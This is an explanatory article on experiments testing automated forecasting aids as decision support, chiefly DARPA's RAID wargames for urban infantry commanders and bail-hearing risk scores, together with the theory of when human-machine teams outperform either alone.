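# Automated forecasts as decision aids in military command and public policy: what the experiments show

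## What a forecasting aid is and what counts as help

A forecasting aid is software that gives a decision maker an estimate of what is likely to happen next, with or without advice on how to respond. Armies, control rooms, courts and relief agencies have uses for such software, and since the 1990s researchers have run experiments to test whether people who use it do better than people who do not. The experiments define "better" in different ways and compare users with anyone from a lone officer to a full staff, so whether an aid counts as helpful depends partly on these choices.

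From 2004 to 2008, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded software for infantry commanders fighting insurgents in cities, under a programme called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). On the commander's electronic map, the software draws a red line from each enemy team's current position to where the team will probably be in 30 minutes. Blue lines suggest moves for the commander's own troops, and the map also marks where the two sides will probably exchange fire. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) lists the software's inputs: a three-dimensional model of the terrain, down to doors, windows and floors; weapon ranges and vehicle speeds; models of tactics; and a stream of machine-readable reports on where everyone is. From these the software works out the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, and assigns a likelihood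 to each.

The commander's job in this scene is command and control, which means directing people and equipment towards a goal as a situation changes. Someone who sends ambulances around a flooded town does the same kind of work, although the term is military. Each option open to the commander is called a course of action, a candidate plan that sets out who does what, where and when. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) also requires each plan to include a reason for the action and some indication of how it will be carried out, and calls for candidates that differ enough to make their advantages and disadvantages clear.

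A battle is also a socio-technical system, meaning that its behaviour depends on how people, organisations and machines affect one another. The enemy teams react to the commander's troops, and the troops depend on their vehicles and radios. Once the commander starts acting on the map, the map and the rules for using it become part of the system too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and concludes that organisations can employ the same technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. An experiment therefore always tests the software together with the people who used it and the instructions they had, and its result may not hold for another unit with the same program and different habits.

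### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast is about what will happen. Recommending what to do requires a view of what is worth having and how much may be given up to get it, which no forecast contains.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a bail hearing decides whether an arrested person goes free on a signature or must deposit cash with the court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the civilian decision aid used there, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the person's age and criminal history to produce three scores, which are forecasts of the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, to recommend either cash or signature. Two counties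 could therefore properly arrive at opposite recommendations from identical scores.

Many tools supply both predictions and suggestions. In the battle, the two are hard to separate because what the enemy does in the next half hour depends on what the commander's own troops do, so the software cannot predict the red moves without assuming some blue ones. Once it has worked out sensible blue moves, it can display them too. Ownby and Kott treat prediction as the main function and the suggestions as a by-product. The red lines are therefore conditional, whether or not anyone reads them that way. They show where the enemy will go if the commander does roughly what the blue lines suggest, and they no longer apply if the commander does something quite different.

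Software meant to do the work of a headquarters staff takes on both forecasting and recommending, because human staffs have long done both. Under NATO doctrine, the planning staff first works out the adversary's possible courses of action, including the most likely and the most dangerous. It then develops options for its own side, tests them against the adversary's where time permits, and recommends one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask for a new one.

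This makes test results hard to interpret. If commanders with the red and blue lines win more often, the forecast or the advice may have helped them, and a commander could follow the blue lines without looking at the red ones. Only an experiment that separates the two outputs can show which one helped.

### Situation awareness

Much of the military work on these tools uses vocabulary from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits her 1995 account with the formal definition of situation awareness. In that account, situation awareness has three levels: seeing the relevant facts (perception), understanding them (comprehension) and anticipating what comes next (projection). For example, a commander notices an enemy team on a street corner, grasps that it is there to cover a retreat, and expects it to be two streets further back in twenty minutes.

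Forecasting aids belong at the level of projection, where *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) places the RAID software. The chapter also distinguishes two estimates that a commander needs from a staff or a machine. The first covers where the enemy's forces are now (most of them normally stay hidden), what they intend, and what tricks they may be playing. The second covers future positions, movements, exchanges of fire and changes in strength. Only the second is strictly a forecast. The chapter does not keep the two fully separate, since it lists the enemy's intent as part of the present situation in one place and as part of projection in another. That seems forgivable, because an intention exists now but matters mainly for what it will lead to.

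Awareness in Endsley's sense is a state of a person, so a commander who misreads an excellent projection on a map, or never looks at it, does not gain awareness from it. It may be more worrying when a commander takes the projection straight from the screen without having seen or understood the facts behind it. That commander can say where the enemy is forecast to be in 30 minutes but has very little to go on when the forecast starts to fail.

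### Compared with whom

To ask whether an aid helps is to ask for a comparison. Experimenters have four to choose from, and they answer different questions.

The simplest comparison is between people who have the aid and similar people who don't, with the same task, information and time. This is the right comparison if the software is going to people who would otherwise work alone.

Other experimenters compared the aid with a human staff. In the RAID wargames, a commander with the software played against the same enemy as a commander with four human experts, two in operations and two in intelligence. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that a commander at this level, below a battalion, would not typically have a dedicated staff during the fight; the experimenters supplied one as a comparison for the software. This is a demanding standard, since a program that matched it could do the work of four skilled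 people. But the comparison doesn't show how much either the program or the staff adds to a commander who has neither, as is usual at this level. The term "unaided baseline" covers both the lone person and the full staff, so it is worth checking which one an experiment used.

A third possibility is the machine alone, the result of following the software's output without human judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues build their method around all three: human alone, human with machine, and machine alone. Leaving out the last can make an aid look more useful than it is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a person working alone gets 70 cases in 100 right, the software alone gets 85, and the person using the software gets 80. The aid has helped the person, but the person has also made the software's answers worse, which can't be seen without the machine-alone figure.

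Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the distinction in symbols. Let X be the truth, H the person's unaided judgement, A the machine's, and F the final decision that comes out of the two. The aid improves on the person if

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

which the 80 against 70 satisfies. Complementarity, the case in which person and machine together do better than either alone, needs a second condition as well,

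Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X),

and 80 against 85 fails it. How much this failure matters depends on the setting. Where the law reserves the decision for a human being, as with a judge, the machine alone is not on offer and a rise from 70 to 80 is a real gain. Where nothing of the kind applies, the same figures are an argument for taking the person out.

A machine can make a person's decisions worse through automation bias, which means following the machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The 2024 article *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a somewhat wider definition by Mosier and colleagues that also covers problems a person overlooks because the software failed to detect them. Campagner and colleagues distinguish eight cases, according to whether the person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision are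 each right or wrong. Automation bias is the case in which the first judgement is right but the machine and the final decision are wrong. They also list the case in which the machine is right but the person sticks to a wrong first judgement. A researcher who counts only the errors a machine causes, and not those it corrects or could have corrected, will get a one-sided view of its effect on users.

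The remaining comparison is with a different aid, such as the same map without the blue lines or with a likelihood beside each red line. Both groups have software, have been trained on it and know that someone is testing a new tool, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the design. This comparison does not show whether either group would have done as well with a paper map.

### Measured by what

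The other choice is what to measure. It also has four broad options, which look much the same in a battle and in a courtroom.

| Measure | Infantry commander in a city | Judge at a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the forecast | Metres between a team's predicted and actual position | How well the risk scores match missed court dates and new crimes |
| Quality of the decision | Whether the plan was sound, given what the commander could know | Whether the choice fits how the person would behave if released |
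| Result in the world | Objectives reached, casualties, harm to bystanders | Missed hearings, new crimes, the costs of jail |
| Time and workload | Minutes to a decision, attention spent on the map | Minutes per case, amount to read |

Accuracy is the easiest kind of help to score, but an experimenter still has to decide whether to score the software's prediction or the commander's belief after seeing it. Kott and colleagues describe scoring the commander's belief by the typical distance between where an enemy unit is and where the commander perceives or projects it to be.

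Luck can make a sound plan fail or a foolish one succeed, so some researchers measure decision quality by having experts judge the plan itself. NATO doctrine includes five tests that can be applied before anyone carries out a plan: whether it is feasible with the time and forces available, whether the likely gain justifies the likely losses, whether it is complete, whether it differs from the alternatives, and whether it would accomplish the mission. These tests require judgment, so two experts may disagree about the same plan.

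People ultimately care about results, but combining them into a single score requires value judgments. The RAID experimenters based their score on progress towards the objective, enemy killed, and the avoidance of friendly losses and collateral casualties. They adjusted the weights for each type of mission and had operational experts review them. This procedure is reasonable, but in a close contest, someone who valued bystanders more and speed less might have declared a different winner.

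Time and workload matter more when a forecast covers only a short period. In its first phase, the RAID programme allowed up to 300 seconds to produce a new prediction, which had to reach at least 30 minutes ahead. If a 30-minute prediction takes the full five minutes to produce, a sixth of the period it covers has passed before the commander sees it.

An aid can easily do better on one of these measures and worse on another. In a hypothetical battle, software and a human staff each forecast where twenty enemy teams will be in half an hour. The software is off by 40 metres for nineteen teams and by 800 metres for the twentieth, an average error of 78 metres. The staff is off by 100 metres for every team, so the software is more accurate on average. But the twentieth team is on its way to attack the building that the commander has orders to protect. A commander who relies on the software leaves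 the side it attacks open and loses the building, while one who relies on the staff has troops there. The average error gives all twenty teams equal weight, so it doesn't reflect how much more the twentieth team's position mattered.

Accuracy can also understate how much a forecast helped when the people it describes can respond. If the map shows a team heading for a bridge and the commander blocks the bridge, the team may turn back. The prediction then turns out wrong, although it gave the commander the information needed. Similarly, once a judge at a bail hearing has required cash from someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss this as the selective labels problem.

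## When a forecast can improve a decision in theory

A forecast has value only if it can lead someone to act differently and get a better result. An official who would evacuate a valley regardless of the river forecast gains nothing from it, however accurate it is. Decision analysts define the value of information as the average result of the best policy a person could follow with the information, minus the average result of the best policy without it. Stanford's *Value-of-Information* notes that, under this definition, free information cannot make anyone worse off, because a person can always ignore it. This assumes the person knows when to ignore it. Decision value is how much better things turn out on average when people use the forecast than when they don't. It depends on what people actually do with the forecast, so it can be negative.

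### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have studied a simple version of this problem since the 1960s. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes a warning system by its hit rate (the share of disasters it warns of) and its false alarm rate (the share of periods without a disaster in which it issues a warning).

Suppose protection costs 10 per period, an unprotected disaster costs 100, and disasters occur in 20% of periods. The system predicts 80% of them and gives false warnings in 10% of the periods without a disaster. Over 100 periods, it gives 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones. An official who acts on every warning protects 24 times, which costs 240, and suffers four disasters without warning, which cost 400. The average cost is 6.4 per period, compared with 10 for always protecting and 20 for never protecting.

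Two other officials receive the same warnings but pay a different price for protection:

| Average cost per period | Protection costs 3 | Protection costs 10 | Protection costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 3 | 10 | 80 |
| Never protect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Obey the warnings | 4.72 | 6.4 | 23.2 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.6 | 2 | 16 |

The forecast is equally accurate in every column, but obeying it does harm in two of them. Protection is worth buying whenever the probability of disaster exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. When the system gives no warning, disaster follows in 4 periods out of 76, or 5.3%. An official who can protect for 3 should therefore do so even without a warning. For this official, the warnings' value of information is zero, and the decision value of obeying them is minus 1.72. When the system does give a warning, disaster follows 16 times in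 24, or 67%, which is too low to justify spending 80 on protection. Obeying the system helps only if protection costs between 5.3 and 66.7.

*Decisions decisions*, from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, puts such results on a scale where 0 is the best policy based on the disaster rate alone and 1 is a perfect oracle. The official who pays 10 gets 0.45. According to the Australian research centre CAWCR, the figure is highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the disaster rate. Here, that user pays 20 and gets 0.7. A supplier who quotes only the highest figure is therefore reporting the value only for users with that ratio.

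Probabilities can serve more users than a single alarm can. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* recommends them because users can then fit the forecast to their own costs. Suppose the system could divide its 76 periods without an alarm into 50 with a 1% risk and 26 with a risk of about 13.5%. The official who pays 3 for protection could then skip it in the 50 low-risk periods and buy it in all the others, which would lower the average cost from 3 to 2.0.

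The model assumes that the official knows the costs, that protection works completely, and that disasters occur independently at a constant rate. Stephenson considers the constant rate a fair approximation over a season or less, but doubts the independence because hot days, for example, come in runs. A flood agency with decades of river records can work with these assumptions. A commander has no long record of comparable nights from which to estimate how often the enemy attacks, and can only guess at the losses an attack would cause.

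Minimizing average losses may also be the wrong goal for someone whom one bad month would ruin. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes on one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest when the warning system gives false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the best false-alarm rate for limiting losses in an unusually bad month is 23%.

People also tire of false alarms. At a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, a warning is worth acting on even if nearly nine in ten turn out false. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, remark that the villagers in the fable stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, apparently without working out the costs and benefits. Users may likewise stop acting on an aid's warnings that are worth following in theory, and the aid then loses its value.

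### Choosing sides in a disagreement

Unlike the official in the model, who has no opinion about the next disaster, commanders and judges have their own views about what will happen, and an aid has to improve on those views.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the machine is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, and that their errors are independent, so that a case which defeats one is no likelier than any other to defeat the other. Both are right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. They disagree in the remaining 38%, where the machine is right in 24 points and the person in 14. If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the final accuracy is

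56% + 38% × (share of disagreements the person resolves correctly).

To beat the machine's 80% accuracy, the person must choose the right answer in more than 24/38, or 63%, of disagreements. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 75% accuracy overall, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

The person would be right in exactly 63% of disagreements by always following the machine. Doing better requires some ability to tell when the machine is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two kinds of loss: one from following the machine too often or too rarely, and one from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, someone who follows the machine in a random 63% of disagreements is right in only 76% of all cases. That person follows the machine as often as it is right in disagreements,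 but would do better to follow it every time.

Independence is also a generous assumption. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when errors correlate. With error rates h for the person and m for the machine, and correlation ρ, it is

hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the person and the machine in the example disagree in only about 20% of cases, and the person must decide over 75% of those correctly. Even a person who always chose the right side would reach only 85% accuracy, compared with 94% under independence.

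### What the theorems rule out

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide a task into types of case and assume that in each type the pair's average error lies between the person's and the machine's. Complementarity, meaning that the pair has a lower average error overall than either alone, is then impossible if one is at least as good as the other in every type, or if the person gives the machine the same weight in every type, such as half.

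Their worked example concerns doctors who grade a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient:

| Average error in grades | Doctor | Algorithm | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

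The pair beats both because each side is much better on one type and the doctor leans the right way. The general condition is that the weight on the person must rise and fall closely enough with the person's relative advantage to make up for being worse on average. If H and A are the average errors of person and algorithm, w is the weight on the person, and a and h are their errors in a given type, the pair achieves complementarity exactly when

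(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, (a − A) − (h − H)).

Here the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, and the difference of 0.05 grades is the pair's gain over the algorithm. The doctor and the algorithm may both find the same type harder, as long as their relative advantage varies enough between types. But the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, complementarity always leaves some type no better off than with the person alone. A public agency may have to defend that to the people affected.

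The person also needs some way of knowing whether the forecast or their own judgment is more likely to be right, and stated confidence is a poor guide. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 70% happen 70% of the time. They look for a fixed rule that turns two such probabilities into a yes or no and never does worse, in any setting, than the less accurate forecaster. The only rules that meet this standard always follow the same forecaster, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and trusting the more confident forecaster each do worse than both forecasters in some settings.

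Calibration describes each forecaster separately, so it is little help in deciding which one to trust when they disagree. Suppose software gives a 90% chance of attack on each of 100 nights, and attacks come on 90 of them. A scout predicts no attack on ten of those nights. Attacks may have come on all ten or on none, so the scout could have been wrong every time or right every time, and the software's record would be the same.

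Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this problem: independent errors, or data on how the two forecasters' predictions and the outcomes are related. Such data take time to collect. Suppose the person in the earlier example resolves 70% of disagreements correctly, enough to raise the pair's accuracy to almost 83%. It would take about 170 disagreements, or some 450 cases, to put that 70% two standard errors above the required 63%. A busy court might see that many cases in a reasonable time, although the selective labels problem leaves gaps in its record of outcomes. A company commander will not see 450 comparable engagements. The exception for certainty is more useful to the commander, because software can safely overrule an impossible estimate, such as that a column will cover 40 kilometres of rubble in half an hour.

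*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that on yes-or-no questions, no rule that combines two forecasts into one between them can achieve complementarity, here meaning that it beats the better forecast in every single case. If one forecast is 60%, the other is 80%, and the event happens, any compromise is worse than 80%. A compromise may still have the best average over many cases. A combined forecast can also lie outside the range between the two. If the starting odds are even and two independent pieces of evidence would justify 70% and 80% separately, they justify about 90% together.

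Guo, Wu and Yiu derive a threshold for the correlation between a person's errors and the software's, above which no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. They only sketch the proof, and their formula contradicts their explanation of whether greater accuracy raises or lowers the threshold, so its exact value deserves little weight. They also exclude discussion that produces a new answer, which matters because a commander can question the software's forecast, send out a patrol and arrive at a plan that neither the commander nor the software had proposed.

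### What each side knows that the other does not

Information that has little value alone can be very valuable when combined with other information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, implies a 6.5% chance of disease, which is perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient based on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

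In their model, the benefit of an aid is the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge minus a penalty for misusing the aid. They focus on one kind of misuse, treating shared evidence as independent. For example, a commander who hears a scout's report on the radio may take a red line on the map as confirmation, even though the software drew the line from the same report. If the person already knows less than half of the machine's information, the machine helps even someone who makes this mistake. With more overlap, a weak machine makes the person do worse. If the overlap is two thirds and the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with, the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone only when the machine's information is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as the person's. Below that range the person should work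 alone, and above it the machine should. When software runs on a unit's own position reports, the unit's commander probably already knows much of the software's information.

People do make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists gave the machine's predictions too little weight and also ignored the correlation between those predictions and their own information.

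Users of a new aid also seldom know how good it is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a cautious user can still be sure of gaining if the machine is known to be at least somewhat informative and its errors do not correlate positively with the user's own. If the errors do correlate positively, the user can be sure of a gain only when the machine is informative enough, and the user's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. The errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 with human errors on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Special prompts turned the correlation negative in only one of the combinations Byun and Wilder tried.

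Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what each side could add. For the machine, they estimate the best score attainable from its output and the person's decisions together, then subtract the best score attainable from the person's decisions alone. To test the measure, they had 421 people guess house prices with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features whose meaning was hidden from the participants, so its output could add more to what they knew. It cut their average percentage error by 6.24 points, against 5.96 for the other model. When the display also highlighted the features behind the new information, the cuts were 6.94 and 5.31. The gap is modest for an experiment designed to produce one, but there would be no gap if a model's usefulness depended only on its accuracy.

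In the same paper's data on people judging whether videos were fake, the machine's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable value of information, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. One response is to divide the cases between the machine and people instead of combining their judgements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, find that the best policy in their setting automates the cases where the machine is confident and leaves the others to people, and that showing people the machine's predictions in those other cases adds almost nothing. This requires a record of the machine's reliability and legal permission to automate, and a commander or a judge may have neither.

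### Opponents who react and effects that come late

In all these models, the person's actions have no effect on the event being forecast. That assumption holds when a town puts up barriers against a storm, but it can fail in war because an enemy can move in response to defences.

Suppose an enemy column can cross a river by a north or a south bridge, and the commander can guard only one. An unguarded crossing does 3 units of damage in the north and 1 in the south, and a guarded crossing fails. If the enemy habitually used the north bridge, the commander would guard it and the enemy would learn to go south. The enemy's safest policy is to choose at random, going north a quarter of the time and south the rest. A forecast of "south" is then right 75% of the time, but knowing these odds doesn't help the commander choose a bridge. Average damage is 0.75 units whether the commander guards the north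 bridge (three quarters of 1) or the south (a quarter of 3).

Real enemies are less careful than this, so studying their habits helps until they notice. Forecasts can also use facts that the enemy cannot change at will. A team on foot can go only so far in 30 minutes, and a sighting of the column on the south road is very useful because it is evidence about this crossing rather than the general odds. The RAID software could rely on such limits because it forecast only half an hour ahead. Over longer periods, the limits rule out less and the enemy's choices matter more. If an enemy makes one important choice every half hour and the software predicts each with 80% accuracy, it will get the first choice right 80% of the time but all of the first six right only 26% of the time.

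When actions take time to have an effect, people have to rely on these longer forecasts. If protection takes three days to put in place, an official can't use a one-day warning, however accurate it is. Suppose that at three days the system in the first example catches only 50% of disasters and gives false alarms in 20% of quiet periods. Following its warnings then costs 12.6 per period, more than the 10 for always protecting, so the system no longer helps the official, even though it was useful at shorter notice.

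Slow effects also delay the learning that the theorems depend on. An agency that makes one large decision a year and sees each result five years later has five results after a decade. By then, other agencies and the people affected have been acting on the same situation for years.

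## Wargames in which software took the place of a commander's staff

In DARPA's RAID wargames, five experienced wargamers controlled the insurgents and could respond to the commander by moving their teams anywhere and using any tactics. The commander got forecasts from either the RAID software or four human experts, so that DARPA could test whether the software could replace the experts. DARPA's target was for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a large staff without it, so a draw would have counted as success.

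### How the software worked

RAID looked for the enemy's best moves by game-tree search, which works through the possible moves, the replies to each, and the replies to those. Chess programs do the same, but in a battle many units move at once, which makes the search far larger. Ownby and Kott estimated the size of the search in their games at about 10^10,700, a one followed by 10,700 zeros.

A technique called Linguistic Geometry made the search manageable. *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes how it works. The program takes one unit and one goal, such as a squad that has to reach a building, and constructs several sequences of actions that would get the squad there. It then adds the countermoves that could stop the squad, the squad's responses to those, and so on. It groups these moves into clusters and does the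 same for other units and goals. Then it searches for the best moves among the clusters, which are far fewer than the individual moves. *Linguistic Geometry* (Stilman, Yakhnis and Umanskiy, 2010) calls the building blocks of such strategies zones.

This search finds moves that a skilful opponent might well make but a frightened or zealous one might not, so another part of RAID estimated each enemy team's state of mind. It used a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities, to connect a team's actions with its likely emotions, goals and temperament. Simulated copies of the fighters then moved through a model of the threats and opportunities around them, somewhat as ants follow scent trails. The software kept the states of mind that best fitted the team's behaviour so far and used them to simulate what the team might do next. The commander saw the result as a label on the map, such as "demoralized"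 or "defend in place".

A separate module looked for deception. It weighed the available sightings against what the enemy would have to give up to attempt a trick and what it would gain if the trick worked. The module's main purpose was to estimate where hidden teams probably were and pass those positions to the search. In 2005 no teams were hidden, so it could look only for feints.

### The 2005 games

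In each game, 18 four-person infantry teams and five armoured vehicles faced 20 three-person insurgent teams in a square kilometre of simulated city. The commander had to attack a target, defend buildings or withdraw to a meeting point.

The same commander played each scenario twice, with the same mission and starting positions, once with RAID and once with the four experts. The two games form a pair of runs, and comparing their scores controls for the commander's skill and the mission's difficulty. Several days separated the games to limit what the commander could learn from the first. The RAID game came first in some pairs and the staff game in others, and nobody reminded the commander which game of the pair was being played. The experimenters kept the enemy players from knowing whether they faced RAID or the staff, and the players said in interviews afterwards that they could not tell.

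Each game lasted about two hours. Every 15 minutes the experimenters paused it and gave the commander new forecasts for the next 30 minutes, along with recommended moves. The commander could also ask for updates between pauses. Four operators turned the commander's orders into movements on the screen, and an Army training simulator calculated who could see and hit whom. Referees monitored all communications, and the experimenters discarded a few pairs in which the procedure had gone wrong.

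Kott and Ownby's slides list the scores from the first experiment, in April 2005. They show two people on the RAID side and four on the human team, which may therefore have been slightly smaller than in Ownby and Kott's description.

| Pair | Score with RAID | Score with staff | RAID's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
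| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | 11.90 |
| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | 3.39 |
| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | 1.79 |

The commander did better with RAID in six of the nine pairs, and the average lead over all nine was 2.8 points. Most of that lead came from pairs 5 and 7. In the other seven, it averaged half a point.

In the second experiment, the average over nine pairs was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. RAID was ahead in five of those nine pairs, and in 11 of 18 across both experiments. With so few pairs, a lead of this size could be due to chance.

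RAID had a much larger advantage in the forecasts themselves. On average, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would be were off by twice as many metres as RAID's. In some games the software predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. For example, it might have predicted that a team would go round the left side of a building when the team actually went round the right. Yet halving the error brought only about three extra points. One possible reason is that the staff's forecasts were already good enough for most of the commander's decisions, so greater precision would seldom have changed what the commander did.

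The enemy players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three. Ownby and Kott do not report the number of false alarms.

In the second experiment, RAID also identified enemy teams with low morale 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff, and the two generally picked out the same teams. The enemy players had been told to act out emotions with certain teams and to log how they did it. During one mission, RAID labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly. The commander chose not to reinforce the flank and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. The players acted out these emotions by moving icons on a screen, so the result is weak evidence that RAID could recognise fear in real fighters.

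### What the comparison leaves out

No commander played without help. A commander alone might have scored far below 72, or about the same, since a staff gives advice but also takes up the commander's time and attention.

Both sides could also see the position, strength and movement of every unit, and RAID's data were entirely accurate. Ownby and Kott explain that this made the problem easier for immature software and was also meant to show that full knowledge does not guarantee victory. Complete information probably helped RAID more than the staff, because a program can follow 20 visible teams at once without losing track of any. The pauses also gave the software time to calculate. It took two minutes on average to produce a new prediction, during which a real enemy would have kept moving.

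Commanders with RAID had to follow its general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. The experimenters wanted these games to reflect what the software had produced, and they mention no such rule for commanders with a staff. The RAID scores are therefore closer to what the software would achieve alone, with an officer handling the details, than to what commanders would achieve if they could use its advice as they saw fit. Such commanders might have ignored good advice or corrected bad advice, and the results don't show which would have been more common.

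The rule also makes it impossible to separate the value of the forecasts from that of the advice. In interviews, the commanders credited both, saying that RAID predicted enemy movements more accurately and that the details of its recommended moves made them appreciate the importance of timing.

The simulator may also have favoured the software. RAID's developers used the same simulator to study both sides' capabilities and tactics, whereas the experts had gained most of their experience elsewhere. RAID might have lost some of its advantage in a city where people and weapons behaved differently from the simulator's models.

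### Games with a hidden enemy

In later experiments, commanders no longer had complete information. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes games in which the commander's side began with the positions of only about 20 to 25% of the enemy. It learned about the rest from sightings and gunfire, while the enemy players used ambushes, concealment and civilian spies. The experimenters divided the games at random between commanders with RAID and commanders with a staff. Each game had its own starting situation, so the RAID and staff games were not paired.

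Kott and Milks measured how accurately RAID and the staff estimated the current positions of enemy teams, which is a different task from forecasting where the teams will be later. They defined the error as the radius at which circles around all the estimated positions together contain half of the actual positions. The error was 76 metres or less in 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60% of the staff's. It was within 50 metres in 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's.

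The difference is large, but the measure leaves out the half of the enemy teams that an estimate locates worst, and those may be the teams a commander has most to fear from. Kott and Milks acknowledge that using a 60% cut-off instead of 50% could change the conclusions significantly. Record-keeping may also have widened the gap, because the software logged a position for every enemy unit every minute, while the staff entered their estimates by hand and produced new ones about every 15 minutes.

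Kott and Milks also explain why they used a human staff as the standard. The error of any estimate depends partly on how well the scouts report and how cleverly the enemy hides, and the software controls neither. They therefore propose to test whether the software is likely to come closer to the truth than experts who receive the same reports:

P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ,

where S is the true situation, S′ the software's estimate, S″ the experts' estimate, and θ the lowest acceptable probability. This is a sensible way to judge the software, but a commander also needs to know the size of the error. An estimate that is 300 metres out can get people killed even if the staff's would have been 400 metres out.

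DARPA does not appear to have published battle scores for these later phases. It must have collected some, because its published criteria for continuing the programme included comparing scores at the end of each phase. In a magazine article of December 2007, reposted as *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008), Kott, the programme's manager, writes that RAID's predictions in nearly two dozen games against a concealed enemy were comparable to the staff's and occasionally significantly more accurate, but he gives no figures. The published evidence that RAID affected the outcome of battles therefore consists of the 18 pairs from 2005, in which both sides could see everything.

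Soldiers also tried RAID in a live exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in August 2007. A company commander used it in a command vehicle, and battalion staff used it at a workstation. The software answered dozens of requests during a typical mission, and Kott describes the soldiers' feedback as encouraging. The article reports no comparison with a company that did not use RAID.

### Why the staffs were less accurate

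In their 2015 chapter, Kott and colleagues report that RAID commanders with more accurate estimates of the enemy's situation and intent tended to achieve better battle scores, which agrees with results from DARPA's separate MDC2 battle simulations. They call the evidence clear but do not say how strong the relationship was. The relationship may also not be entirely causal, because an enemy with a simple plan is easier to predict and to beat. Accuracy and scores could therefore rise together even if the commander made no use of the forecast.

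Psychologists and military experts found that the staffs and the software reasoned in many similar ways. Kott and colleagues attribute the staffs' larger errors mainly to cognitive biases, especially fixation on familiar patterns. Staff members would interpret the enemy's situation through a learned pattern or doctrine, then discount evidence that contradicted their interpretation. An inventive opponent could exploit this, and the enemy players had no preset plan.

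The people interviewed after the 2005 games gave a simpler explanation, which was that RAID kept track of every team, forgot nothing and was not distracted by single events. An overloaded staff and a stubborn one could make the same errors on a map, so the location data alone cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be.

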